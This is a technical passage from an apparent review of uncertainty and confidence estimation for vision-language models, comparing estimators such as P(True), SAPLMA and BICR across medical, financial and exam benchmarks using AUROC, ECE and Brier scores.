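The pooled AUROC can rise while the AUROC for most individual models falls, because pooling compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, regardless of which models produced them. With these base accuracies, both answers come from the same model in only about 19% of the English pairs and 17% of the Chinese ones. In the other pairs, an estimator improves the pooled figure by giving weaker models lower scores overall, even if it doesn't separate any one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

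LLaVA-NeXT-13B probably accounts for much of the rise. Pairs that match one of its errors with another model's correct answer make up 23% of all pairs in English and 27% in Chinese. P(True) tends to be low for this model, so it should rank the correct answer higher in most of those pairs. On VLCB's English financial questions, the published accuracy and F1 figures imply that about 15% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers score above 0.5, compared with about 96% of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

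These comparisons between models don't help an office that uses only one. For most of the models tested, P(True) would rank answers about Chinese documents less well than answers about English ones. The study doesn't report how large the declines are, but they show that a method without a training set can still perform worse when the domain changes. The VLM itself has a training set, and a model that reads Chinese charts less well may also be worse at checking its answers about them.

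### Are P(True)'s wins an artifact?

VLCB reports a similar result but dismisses it. On both versions of MMMU-Pro, P(True) has the highest AUROC of the eight estimators for all five models. The table gives AUROC in percent for the four-option version.

| | Words per answer | P(True) | Self-Probing | Prompt Ensembles | BICR | Best trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 | 69.0 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 (BICR) |
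| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 69.5 | 59.0 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 66.8 (P(I Know)) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 23 | 70.9 | 56.5 | 51.4 | 63.7 | 65.1 (SAPLMA) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 31 | 76.2 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 45.7 | 67.7 (CCPS) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 35 | 77.6 | 70.3 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.2 (SAPLMA) |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute these wins to saturation. They argue that self-report methods give almost every answer nearly the same high score, and that this produces an "accidentally high AUROC" on small datasets.

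The definition of AUROC doesn't support this. Identical scores would give an AUROC of exactly 50%, but if the scores were only close, such as 0.97 and 0.99, their order would still determine the AUROC. If that order is unrelated to correctness, the AUROC is 50% on average, however small the dataset.

These datasets are large enough that noise can't explain P(True)'s above-chance AUROC. With about 1,700 questions, the AUROC of an estimator that ranked at random would have a standard error of 1.4 to 1.8 points, depending on the model's base accuracy. P(True)'s results are at least 13 standard errors above 50%. Its lead over the best trained estimator is less certain. The 2.7-point leads on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B could be chance, but the leads of 6 to 17 points on the other three models are too large for that.

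P(True)'s scores on these questions aren't uniformly high either. Going by the published accuracy and F1 figures, it scores between a quarter and three-quarters of the answers above 0.5, depending on the model. Prompt Ensembles comes closer, giving most answers high scores, but its AUROC is below 50% for three of the five models.

The later financial results also count against the saturation argument. FinChart-Bench has 7,019 questions per model, and a self-report method still leads there. P(True)'s eight wins come from comparisons within single models, so mixing models can't explain them.

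Answer length may better explain the largest gaps. P(True)'s lead over BICR is smallest on Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes 5 words per answer on average, and largest on DeepSeek-VL2 and InternVL3.5-14B, which write more than 30. The 64-token limit probably cuts off some of those longer answers, which the judge then marks wrong. P(True) can account for this because it uses the model's generated answer, whereas BICR uses only the prompt. If so, part of the lead comes from detecting unfinished answers rather than misread images. This can't explain the whole lead, because SAPLMA and InternalInspector also use the generated answer and still rank less well.

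The models answer 84% to 89% of POPE questions correctly, but the paper states that accuracy is around 50% and that P(True) puts virtually every answer into one high-confidence bin. The 50% figure is actually how often P(True), with a cut-off at 0.5, agrees with the judge. If nearly all the scores were high, this agreement would be close to the models' accuracy.

For four of the five models, the agreement is between 49.9% and 50.1%. One possible cause is that POPE's questions and the question that P(True) adds both take "yes" or "no" as an answer. If the model repeats its first answer instead of judging it, every "yes" gets a high score and every "no" a low one, whether or not it is correct. The score then agrees with the judge exactly when the object is in the picture, which is true of half of POPE's questions.

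This explanation is untested, but researchers could check it by changing the options to "right" and "wrong". If it holds, a flaw in one prompt contributes to P(True)'s low pooled AUROC on VLCB, where POPE makes up 29% of the questions. It would also show that a method can depend on one question format even without a training set.

### Overconfidence

The main objection to self-reports is that models state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Khanmohammadi et al. cite three earlier studies of VLMs for this (Chen et al., 2025; Xuan et al., 2025; Dang et al., 2026). According to their summary, stated confidence tracks correctness poorly, and neither better prompts nor temperature scaling fixes it. In their own financial study, they found that 87% to 94% of the wrong answers had a Self-Probing score above 0.8, compared with 35% to 47% for P(True).

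*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight VLMs, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on three sets of questions about medical images. Its main measure of confidence was agreement between repeated answers. Each model answered each question 20 times, and answers with the same meaning counted as the same answer.

All eight models were overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, had an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 61%. Larger models were no better calibrated overall. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 30 points at 2 billion parameters, 34 at 8 billion and 30 at 32 billion. All of these models are small compared with current commercial systems, so the pattern may not hold for the most capable models.

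The researchers also compared more than eight ways of obtaining a confidence score. These included prompting the model to reason step by step, warning it of a penalty for mistakes, and splitting the task into stages. No strategy improved calibration consistently. Most variants of the request for a percentage did no better than the basic request, and they often did worse. The partial exception was Top-K, which asks the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. On open-ended questions, it lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.356, averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

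Platt scaling worked far better. This method fits an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into a probability:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × old score + b)))

Platt scaling fits the constants a and b to graded answers. It cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed-ended ones, such as yes-or-no questions. These figures somewhat understate the remaining error, because most of the scores fall into a few bins. With the same number of answers in each bin, the error after scaling was about 0.10 on both types of question, still much lower than before.

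This result is consistent with the reported failure of temperature scaling. That method divides a score's log-odds by a constant, so it can move a score towards 0.5 but never past it. If a model states 95% confidence and is right 30% of the time, temperature scaling can't lower the score enough, but Platt scaling can because its constant b shifts all the scores.

However, Byun and colleagues fitted the curve on one part of each question set and tested it on another. A user who does the same in a new domain needs graded answers from that domain, and so loses the main advantage of a method that needs no training. A curve fitted on photographs could be wrong on scans for the same reasons a probe could be.

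The ranking from stated percentages was weak, and Platt scaling can't improve it because scaling keeps the scores in the same order. On closed-ended questions, AUROC was 60% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 56% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 52% for InternVL3-8B. On open-ended questions, it was 71% for the Qwen model and 61% for the InternVL model. P(True)'s good results in finance therefore don't extend to every kind of self-report.

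To improve the ranking, the researchers added a second signal intended to detect answers that don't depend on the image. Such detectors change the image and measure how much the model's output changes. Combining this signal with the confidence score raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average across the eight models, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions. On closed-ended questions, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" was more informative than stated confidence. As with P(True) and Self-Probing, the model's token scores contained information that its stated percentage did not.

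An office with no graded answers can still use P(True) to decide which answers to check first. But it has no basis for treating a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, or for deciding when it can safely stop checking.

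## The case that confidence is only as good as the model's competence

P(True) and the trained probes all rank answers better on some kinds of questions than on others. One explanation is that the VLM is better at those kinds of questions. On this view, estimators fail in new domains mainly because the model is weak there, and benchmarks that compare estimators don't measure this larger cause. If so, a hospital whose VLM can't interpret tissue slides should look for a better VLM rather than a better probe.

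Guessing offers a simple mechanism. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest, with a probability g of being right. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)g. An ideal estimator could separate known answers from guesses, but it couldn't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

AUROC = 1 − ½ × (1 − k)g / [k + (1 − k)g]

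where the fraction is the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses. With four options, g is 0.25.

| Questions the model knows | Accuracy | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.0% | 97% |
| 60% | 70.0% | 93% |
| 30% | 47.5% | 82% |
| 10% | 32.5% | 65% |

Real models also have partial knowledge and false beliefs, so these ceilings are only a rough guide. They don't apply to questions that are nearly impossible to guess, such as the exact price in a chart, because g is then close to zero and even a weak model could have an AUROC near 100%.

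### Eight uncertainty methods on medical images

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested 12 VLMs on 1,680 multiple-choice questions from GMAI-MMBench, 210 for each of eight image types, including MRI, X-ray and endoscopy. Eleven of the models have public weights, including two versions of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine. The twelfth is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini.

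Each model answered every question ten times with some randomness, for up to four orderings of the options. The majority answer counted towards the model's accuracy. The eight methods need no training and measure uncertainty, the opposite of confidence.

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Label NLL | How improbable the chosen option letter was |
| ANLL | How improbable the answer's tokens were on average |
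| Max NLL | How improbable the least likely token was |
| Sample Consistency | Share of the repeated answers that differ from the majority |
| Semantic Entropy | How widely the repeated answers spread over the options |
| PRO | Entropy of the probabilities of the repeated answers |
| EigenEmbed, Radial Dispersion Score | How far apart the answers lie when another model converts them to vectors |

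Accuracy ranged from 33.9% for Molmo-7B to 47.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Label NLL was among the best methods for ranking answers on 11 of the 12 models, even though it can work with a single answer.

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, both ranking and calibration were best on MRI scans, where its accuracy was 69.3%. They were worst on endoscopy (34.2% accuracy) and tissue slides (32.3%), where no method had an AUROC much above 60%. If the questions had four options, the guessing formula would cap AUROC on tissue slides at about 65%, so a better estimator could have raised it only slightly.

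Fazla and colleagues also calculated the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the eight image types for each of the 96 combinations of model and method. It was at least 0.5 in 74 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each correlation rests on eight points and all 96 use the same questions. Most of the exceptions came from the Molmo and MedGemma models. For Molmo-7B with Label NLL, the correlation was −0.50.

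All 12 models answered the same questions, so they can also be compared with each other. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its best AUROC is about 0.79. But MedGemma-27B and LLaVA-v1.6-34B have best AUROCs of 56% and 67%, despite almost the same accuracy (39.3% and 39.0%). The guessing formula gives both a ceiling of about 74%. Competence may limit how high a model's AUROC can be, but it doesn't determine how close the model gets to that limit.

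Calibration followed accuracy less closely. ECE in this study also depends on how the researchers scaled uncertainty to between 0 and 1. They divided each method's values by a near-maximum value from 1,000 other questions. If a few values are very large, typical ones end up near zero and the method looks overconfident.

### Removing the correct option

The study then added the option "None of the options is correct" to the questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points when the right answer was still present, and by 12.3 to 32.7 points when the new option replaced it.

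Uncertainty should have risen with the errors, but it barely did. On a scale from 0 to 100, average uncertainty under Label NLL rose by at most 5.5 points in any model and fell by 28 in Molmo-7B. ECE got worse for every model and method. In eight of the 12 models, the AUROC of Label NLL fell below 50%, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B was a partial exception. Its accuracy fell by 15.6 points, but its repeated answers also disagreed with each other more, which raised Sample Consistency's uncertainty by 11.3 points. The method's ECE rose by only 2.5 points. GPT-4.1 Mini lost 12.3 points of accuracy, but its answers hardly disagreed more than before.

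The fall in accuracy must partly reflect most of the models avoiding the "none" option, not just how well they understand the images. Ten of the 12 scored below 20% when "none" was the right answer, and Molmo-7B scored 1.6%. Random guessing among at most five options would score at least 20%. The models may have avoided "none" because it was rarely correct in their training data. The result is still a warning for clinical use, where the right diagnosis may be missing from a list.

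Uncertainty on the original question helped predict which correct answers would become wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Label NLL predicted these changes with an AUROC of 80% when "none" was an extra option and 65% when it replaced the right answer, compared with 77% and 63% for GPT-4.1 Mini. This fits the competence view, since a model that can determine why an option is right should be more likely to detect when that option is missing.

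However, the analysis covers only answers that were initially correct, and a user can't identify those without graded answers. An answer may also be right even if it would change when the options change. A clinician could use high uncertainty to flag answers that might change, but Fazla and colleagues caution that the signal is too weak and inconsistent to predict individual changes reliably.

### The correlation in finance

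In their financial study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues took the highest AUROC among the seven estimators for each of the 20 combinations of model and condition. These values had a correlation of 0.68 with base accuracy, so differences in accuracy account for a little under half of their variance. The metric alone can't explain this correlation, because AUROC doesn't automatically rise with base accuracy. But even if the 20 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.86, and they aren't independent because they share models and questions.

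The mix of models could explain much of the correlation. LLaVA-NeXT-13B and DeepSeek-VL2 don't exceed 44.9% accuracy in any condition, while the other three models exceed 46% in 11 of their 12 combinations. Sorting the points by accuracy therefore nearly separates the two weaker models from the other three, and those two may have a poor confidence signal for reasons other than low accuracy. Correlations within each model would help settle this, but the study doesn't report them. Its bilingual comparison suggests that accuracy isn't the only factor, because P(True) ranked answers less well in Chinese even for models whose accuracy hardly changed.

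Task format matters too. The best estimators have an AUROC near 80% when the task is to read text in an image, but most are near 50% on true/false questions. If models also read text more accurately than they do other tasks, format could help create the correlation. True/false questions would weaken it, because guessing alone gets half of them right. The clinical study largely avoids this problem by using only multiple-choice questions.

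Answer length is less likely to create the correlation between accuracy and AUROC. Some estimators can detect unfinished answers, which would raise AUROC where accuracy is low and so weaken the correlation. The financial study doesn't report answer lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown. Cut-off answers are a minor concern in the clinical study because models had to start with the option letter.

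In VLCB, the models are most accurate on everyday photographs, which are also what the probes were trained on. If a probe does worse on charts, the cause could be the VLM's lower accuracy on them, the probe's lack of training on them, or both. The clinical study's methods have no such training set, so its results are better evidence for the competence view.

P(True) also has no training set, but its results in VLCB don't follow accuracy. The table gives Khanmohammadi and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-VL-8B.

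| Test set | Base accuracy | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.7% | 55.4% |
| GQA, held out | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| MME-Finance | 51.7% | 79.6% |
| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 37.2% | 68.6% |

The POPE result may come from the overlap between POPE's yes-or-no questions and P(True)'s prompt. Even without POPE, P(True) ranks answers better on the ten-option exam questions than on GQA, where the model is right almost twice as often. Guessing could explain part of this, because a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer is a company name, a figure or one of ten options, but GQA's short answers are easier to guess.

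### Asking a model to abstain

Another way to test whether a model recognizes its own limits is to let it decline to answer. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, did this with six VLMs, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B. A journal published the work in 2026 as *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*

The models sorted photographs into ten everyday categories, such as dogs and cars. The researchers added noise, blur and other damage to 1,000 images. Without an instruction to abstain, accuracy fell as the damage got worse. When the prompt told the models to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, they rejected more of the badly damaged ones and were much more accurate on the rest. With undamaged photographs, 40% of which fitted none of the categories, at least 96% of each model's rejections were correct.

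The models also sorted 5,000 telescope images of galaxies into four shape categories. Volunteers had already classified these images, and their disagreement indicated how ambiguous each image was. The models' accuracy fell as disagreement rose, but the same option to abstain improved it only marginally.

To look for other signs of uncertainty, Wang and Nalisnick had each model write 20 captions for an image and measured how much the captions differed in meaning. Captions became more varied as photographs became noisier, but not as galaxies became more ambiguous. Confidence based on repeated answers didn't change with ambiguity either.

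The galaxy paper suggests that the models know too little about galaxies to recognize an ambiguous one. It didn't test a VLM with specialist training, so this remains a hypothesis. The clinical study gives some reason for doubt, because its two medical models had the worst calibration overall and were less accurate than all four Qwen models.

A test with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, was harder to interpret. The models had to label each recording normal or abnormal, and reject images of random lines. GPT-4o mini rejected all the random lines, but also nearly nine in ten real ECGs. The study counts the rejected ECGs as mistakes. But the prompt allowed "unknown" for recordings the model couldn't classify, so declining may have been the right response for a model that can't interpret ECGs.

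### Missing signal or missed signal

An estimator with an AUROC near 50% may fail because the model contains no information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Alternatively, the model may contain that information in a form the estimator can't use. The first problem calls for a better VLM, but a different estimator or a few graded answers from the domain could solve the second.

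The financial study describes its figures as the best attainable AUROC, but they are only the highest scores among seven estimators, none of which was trained on financial data. Another estimator might do well where all seven did badly.

Some estimators do miss signals that others detect. For example, P(True) has a large lead over BICR on DeepSeek-VL2's exam answers, though some of that lead may come from detecting unfinished answers. On Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to medical questions, P(I Know) has an AUROC of 68% and SAPLMA 60%, although both were trained on the same GQA questions. The clinical study's untrained methods also differ, with an AUROC of 67% for Label NLL and 59% for Max NLL on Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

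A more direct test would train a probe on graded answers from the weak domain and evaluate it on held-out answers from the same domain. If the probe ranked those answers well, the model must have had a useful signal. Probes passed this test in the text-only experiments by Stacey and colleagues, so at least part of their failure on other datasets came from missing a signal that was present. Neither the clinical study nor the galaxy study included such a probe, so their results can't show whether a model lacked a useful signal or the chosen methods missed it.

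### What stronger models might change

If the competence view is right, the same estimator should rank answers better when the VLM is replaced with a stronger one. The Qwen models in the clinical study fit this prediction, as the best AUROC rose from 66% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 72% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. However, calibration worsened, with the lowest ECE rising from 0.125 to 0.197. GPT-4.1 Mini was the third most accurate of the 12 models, but its ECE was at least 0.39 with every method. A stronger model may therefore still need graded answers for calibration.

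None of these studies tested a current frontier model, and the most accurate model in the clinical study got fewer than half the questions right. Frontier models still have weak areas, which a high overall accuracy can hide. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 1.4% on the hardest candlestick questions.

If a stronger model guesses less, a larger share of its errors may be wrong answers given with high confidence, which are harder to detect than guesses. AUROC could then stop rising with accuracy, or even fall. Researchers could test this by repeating the clinical study with a model that answers most of the questions correctly. If the developer doesn't provide token probabilities, they could still measure how often the model's answers to the same question disagree.

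## What per-domain results show that in-distribution scores hide

The best probes perform well on held-out GQA questions. SAPLMA, for example, has an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 79.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. But little of that performance carries over to some of the VLCB test sets, for which Khanmohammadi and colleagues report separate results.

| SAPLMA on Qwen3-VL-8B | Base accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
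|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, held out | 69.0% | 0.037 | 79.9% |
| POPE | 88.7% | 0.037 | 79.7% |
| MME-Finance | 51.7% | 0.100 | 74.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 47.1% | 0.320 | 62.9% |
| GMAI-MMBench (medical) | 52.3% | 0.342 | 59.6% |
| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 37.2% | 0.401 | 61.4% |

SAPLMA does as well on POPE as on GQA, which has similar photographs and questions. On the ten-option exam questions, its ECE is nearly eleven times as high.

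Probes for text-only models also transfer better to data that resembles their training data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transfer reasonably well to other datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently to other domains. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred better between tasks whose hidden states overlapped more.

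### Lower accuracy explains only part of the drop

Qwen3-VL-8B is right less often on scans and exam questions than on GQA. Lower accuracy alone would make previously calibrated confidence scores too high, but it would not change AUROC. SAPLMA's AUROC falls by about 20 points on both scans and exam questions, so lower accuracy alone does not explain its results.

The published figures also give a rough estimate of how much ECE the lower accuracy alone would have caused. On GQA, SAPLMA's Brier score is 0.163, compared with 0.214 for a constant score equal to the base accuracy. For a calibrated estimator, dividing the difference by 0.214 gives the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, which here is about 0.24. Right answers therefore average about 0.76 and wrong ones about 0.52. If these averages stayed the same and only the share of right answers changed, ECE would be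 about 0.13 on the scans and 0.24 on the ten-option questions, compared with actual values of 0.34 and 0.40.

SAPLMA's average score was probably higher on the medical scans than on GQA's everyday photographs. On the scans, an ECE of 0.342 is compatible with an average score of up to 0.87, and the Brier score of 0.362 is close to what a constant score of 0.87 would get. On GQA, the average can't be above 0.73. A fall in base accuracy would have lowered the average score on the scans instead.

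The size of the error also varies by chance between training runs. Across SAPLMA's five runs, the standard deviation on the ten-option questions is 0.4 points for AUROC but 4.8 for ECE. ECE varies even more for BICR on LLaVA-NeXT-13B, by 11.9 points on the ten-option questions compared with 2.5 on GQA, while AUROC on the ten-option questions varies by only 0.7. The runs rank unfamiliar answers similarly but differ in how high they score them, probably because GQA's labels don't determine how high scores should be in other domains.

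### Choosing an estimator by its GQA results

An estimator chosen using only GQA data would often be the wrong choice for exam questions. On GQA, BICR has a higher ECE than P(I Know) for all five models (0.059 to 0.117, compared with 0.030 to 0.067). On the ten-option MMMU-Pro, BICR's ECE is lower for all five, by 0.14 to 0.29.

The next table shows VLCB's own selection score, which combines AUROC and ECE, computed from the published results on held-out GQA. BICR doesn't rank first on this score for any model.

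| Model | Best estimator on GQA | Its ECE on GQA | BICR's ECE on GQA | Its ECE on 10-option MMMU-Pro | BICR's ECE on 10-option MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SAPLMA | 0.037 | 0.117 | 0.401 | 0.125 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | CCPS | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.588 | 0.255 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | P(I Know) | 0.048 | 0.111 | 0.493 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | P(I Know) | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.431 | 0.149 |
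| Gemma-3-27B | SAPLMA | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.167 | 0.162 |

Choosing an estimator by its GQA results sometimes works. On financial charts, SAPLMA has a lower Brier score than BICR for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B, the two models for which the GQA results favour it. But a user can't tell in advance from GQA results whether another domain will give results like those for charts or those for exam questions.

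### Does BICR simply give lower scores?

BICR may do better on unfamiliar questions simply because it gives lower confidence scores overall. The models are much less accurate on scans, charts and exams, so most estimators are overconfident there. Lowering every score would make an estimator look better on these sets and worse on GQA, whether or not it could tell which answers were wrong.

The reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, fit this explanation. With the five models combined, every estimator is overconfident on the medical, financial and exam questions, BICR the least. On POPE, most estimators are slightly underconfident, and the confidence scores from P(I Know) and InternalInspector are closer to accuracy than BICR's.

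The table gives the approximate shares of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that score above 0.5, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 figures.

| Test set | Answers that are correct | BICR scores above 0.5 | P(I Know) scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| GQA, held out | 69% | 56% | 69% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 52% | 28% | 82% |
| MME-Finance | 52% | 33% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 47% | 33% | 87% |
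| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 37% | 42% | 92% |

BICR gives fewer high scores on every test set. The difference is 13 points on GQA and about 50 on the exam questions and scans, so a fixed downward shift probably doesn't fully explain it. BICR seems to lower its scores more when the questions are unfamiliar, which is useful because the models are less accurate on them.

However, this caution doesn't track accuracy closely. Of the four unfamiliar sets, the ten-option questions have the lowest accuracy but the largest share of BICR scores above 0.5. On InternVL3.5-14B, the share rises from about 56% on GQA to 62% on the ten-option questions, although accuracy falls from 68% to 31%.

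BICR also ranks answers to the ten-option questions little better than P(I Know) does. Its AUROC is 1 to 3 points higher on four models and 5 points lower on Gemma-3-27B. Most of its calibration advantage on these questions must therefore come from the overall level of its scores.

The DeepSeek-VL2 results show that an estimator can set the overall level of its scores better than others and still rank answers badly. The model gets 10.7% of the ten-option questions right, and BICR has by far the lowest ECE of the eight estimators, at 0.149. But BICR's AUROC is 43.0%, so it tends to score wrong answers above right ones. With about 185 correct answers, that AUROC is about three standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. Khanmohammadi and colleagues highlight that, with a cut-off at 0.5, BICR's scores match the judge's labels 84.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the next-best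 estimator. Rejecting every answer would match them 89% of the time. They do caution that the ranking is unreliable here and that these results are not a win on both counts.

Part of the cause may be that BICR uses only the prompt, so it can't detect answers that the 64-token limit cut off. P(I Know), which also uses only the prompt, has an AUROC of 40.2%. The three probes that use the generated answer range from 49.9% to 65.9%.

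Below-chance results also occur in text-only models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on the text model Llama-3.3-70B, and each had an AUROC above 95% on its own domain. But a probe trained on one particular kind of lying fell to about 28% on other kinds of false statement. Probes trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset, so the hidden states contained a signal that worked across domains, but training on one domain had not been enough to find it.

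### Estimators compared with a constant

The Brier score reflects both the level and the ranking of confidence scores, so it gives a fairer comparison than ECE. The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B's Brier scores with p(1 − p), the score of a constant confidence equal to the base accuracy p. VLCB doesn't include this reference, but it follows from the published base accuracies.

| Brier score | Constant | SAPLMA | P(I Know) | InternalInspector | BICR |
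|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.100 | 0.087 | **0.082** | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| GQA, held out | 0.214 | **0.163** | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.186 |
| MME-Finance | 0.250 | **0.214** | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.243 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 0.249 | 0.362 | 0.249 | **0.246** | 0.253 |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 0.249 | 0.347 | 0.301 | 0.254 | **0.233** |
| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 0.234 | 0.398 | 0.400 | 0.255 | **0.231** |

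On GQA, SAPLMA improves on the constant by about a quarter. On medical images, the best estimator improves on the constant by about 1%, which is less than the variation between training runs. CCPS and the three self-report methods are far worse than the constant on all four unfamiliar sets.

Qwen3-VL-8B gives the most favourable results of the five models. On GQA and POPE, the best of the eight estimators beats the constant for every model. On the medical, financial and two exam sets, the best estimator beats the constant in only eight of the 20 combinations of model and test set, and by more than 0.01 in three.

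This reference has an advantage over the estimators because it uses the model's accuracy in the new domain, but a small graded sample is enough to estimate that accuracy. If a hospital graded 100 randomly chosen answers and used the share it found correct as a constant score, the expected Brier score would be at most 0.0025 above p(1 − p).

A user with no graded answers could give every answer a score of 0.5, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25. Over the 20 combinations, BICR's Brier score averages about 0.246, SAPLMA's about 0.34, and P(I Know)'s about 0.32.

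Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that BICR has the lowest average ECE of the eight estimators on these four test sets. On three of them, a constant confidence of 0.5 would have had an even lower ECE.

| Average ECE over five models | BICR | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GMAI-MMBench | 0.142 | 0.083 |
| MME-Finance | 0.166 | 0.118 |
| MMMU-Pro, 4 options | 0.149 | 0.143 |
| MMMU-Pro, 10 options | 0.194 | 0.233 |

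BICR is still more useful than a constant score. Its AUROC is between 56% and 70% in 18 of the 20 combinations, so a reviewer can use it to decide which answers to check first. But as probabilities, its scores on unfamiliar questions are hardly better than a constant.

### Object hallucination

POPE is the clearest success for transfer. P(I Know) has an AUROC between 80% and 89% across the five models, higher than on GQA for every model. One reason may be that POPE's questions are simpler and vary less, since they all have the same form.

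A low ECE can be misleading even on in-distribution data. Prompt Ensembles has the lowest ECE on Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, at 0.014, but its Brier score is 0.098, compared with 0.100 for the constant. Its scores average close to the model's 89% accuracy but give little information about whether an individual answer is correct. InternalInspector has an ECE of 0.045 on LLaVA-NeXT-13B but an AUROC of 57%, so a probe can rank answers poorly even on photographs much like those it was trained on.

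BICR's cautious confidence estimates hurt its Brier score on these easy questions. On Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC is 78.5%, but its Brier score of 0.136 is slightly worse than the constant baseline's 0.134.

### Medical images

All the trained probes are worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on medical questions than on GQA. P(I Know) loses between 10 and 16 points of AUROC, depending on the model, and SAPLMA loses between 12 and 28. On Gemma-3-27B, SAPLMA falls from 77.6% to 49.6%, which is no better than guessing. The medical set has 4,549 questions, so sampling error on these figures is only about two points either way.

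No estimator is reliably best. P(I Know) has the highest AUROC on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B, CCPS on LLaVA-NeXT-13B, P(True) on InternVL3.5-14B, and Prompt Ensembles on DeepSeek-VL2. None of these AUROCs exceeds 69%.

The best estimator also depends on whether the user has graded answers. On Gemma-3-27B, P(I Know) has an AUROC of 64.4% and an ECE of 0.262, while BICR has 62.4% and 0.115. A hospital with graded answers for a few hundred scans could recalibrate P(I Know) and keep its slightly better ranking. Without graded answers, BICR's scores would be less misleading, though still not accurate enough to use as probabilities.

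### Financial charts

Some probes are better calibrated on charts than on medical images, even though charts look less like everyday photographs than many medical images do. SAPLMA's ECE on Qwen3-VL-8B is 0.100 on charts and 0.342 on medical scans, although the model's accuracy is almost the same on both. On four of the five models, SAPLMA is better calibrated on charts than on any of the three multiple-choice sets. On the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, this holds for all but the four-option exam questions.

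Question format may be part of the reason. GQA and MME-Finance questions require short free-form answers, whereas the medical and exam questions are multiple-choice. SAPLMA uses the hidden state at the end of the answer, which may be quite different after an option letter than after a word or a number. If so, the multiple-choice format explains some of the apparent failure on medical images. Researchers could test this by removing the options from the medical questions or adding options to some GQA questions.

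Self-report methods rank chart answers best on four of the five models, with AUROCs between 77% and 82%. P(True) ranks them best on three of those four models, but its ECE on the three is between 0.39 and 0.50.

Trained probes can be poorly calibrated when the model is weak in the new domain. LLaVA-NeXT-13B answers 21.7% of the chart questions correctly, and the probes' ECEs range from 0.365 for BICR to 0.594 for CCPS. The CCPS figure implies an average confidence score of about 80%, although nearly four in five answers are wrong.

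VLCB doesn't break these results down by task. The 892 questions include 178 on reading text, 229 on spatial awareness and 175 on numerical calculation. If models read text well and calculate badly, an estimator could get a good AUROC by recognizing the type of question, without being able to tell a correct calculation from an incorrect one.

### College exam questions

The two versions of MMMU-Pro come closest to a controlled experiment. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy falls by 10 points when the number of options increases from four to ten.

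| | AUROC, 4 options | AUROC, 10 options | ECE, 4 options | ECE, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 62.9% | 61.4% | 0.320 | 0.401 |
| P(I Know) | 65.8% | 65.8% | 0.255 | 0.415 |
| InternalInspector | 65.9% | 67.2% | 0.150 | 0.197 |
| BICR | 66.3% | 66.5% | 0.063 | 0.125 |

AUROC hardly changes, while calibration gets worse for all four probes. A drop in base accuracy alone would produce roughly this pattern. The model's accuracy falls by 10 points, so an overconfident probe's ECE would rise by 10 points if its scores stayed the same. SAPLMA's ECE rises by 8, so its scores barely change on the harder version. P(I Know)'s rises by 16, which suggests that it became more confident as the questions became harder. The ten-option prompts are also longer, averaging 78 words instead of 54, and this probe may respond to length or layout as well as difficulty.

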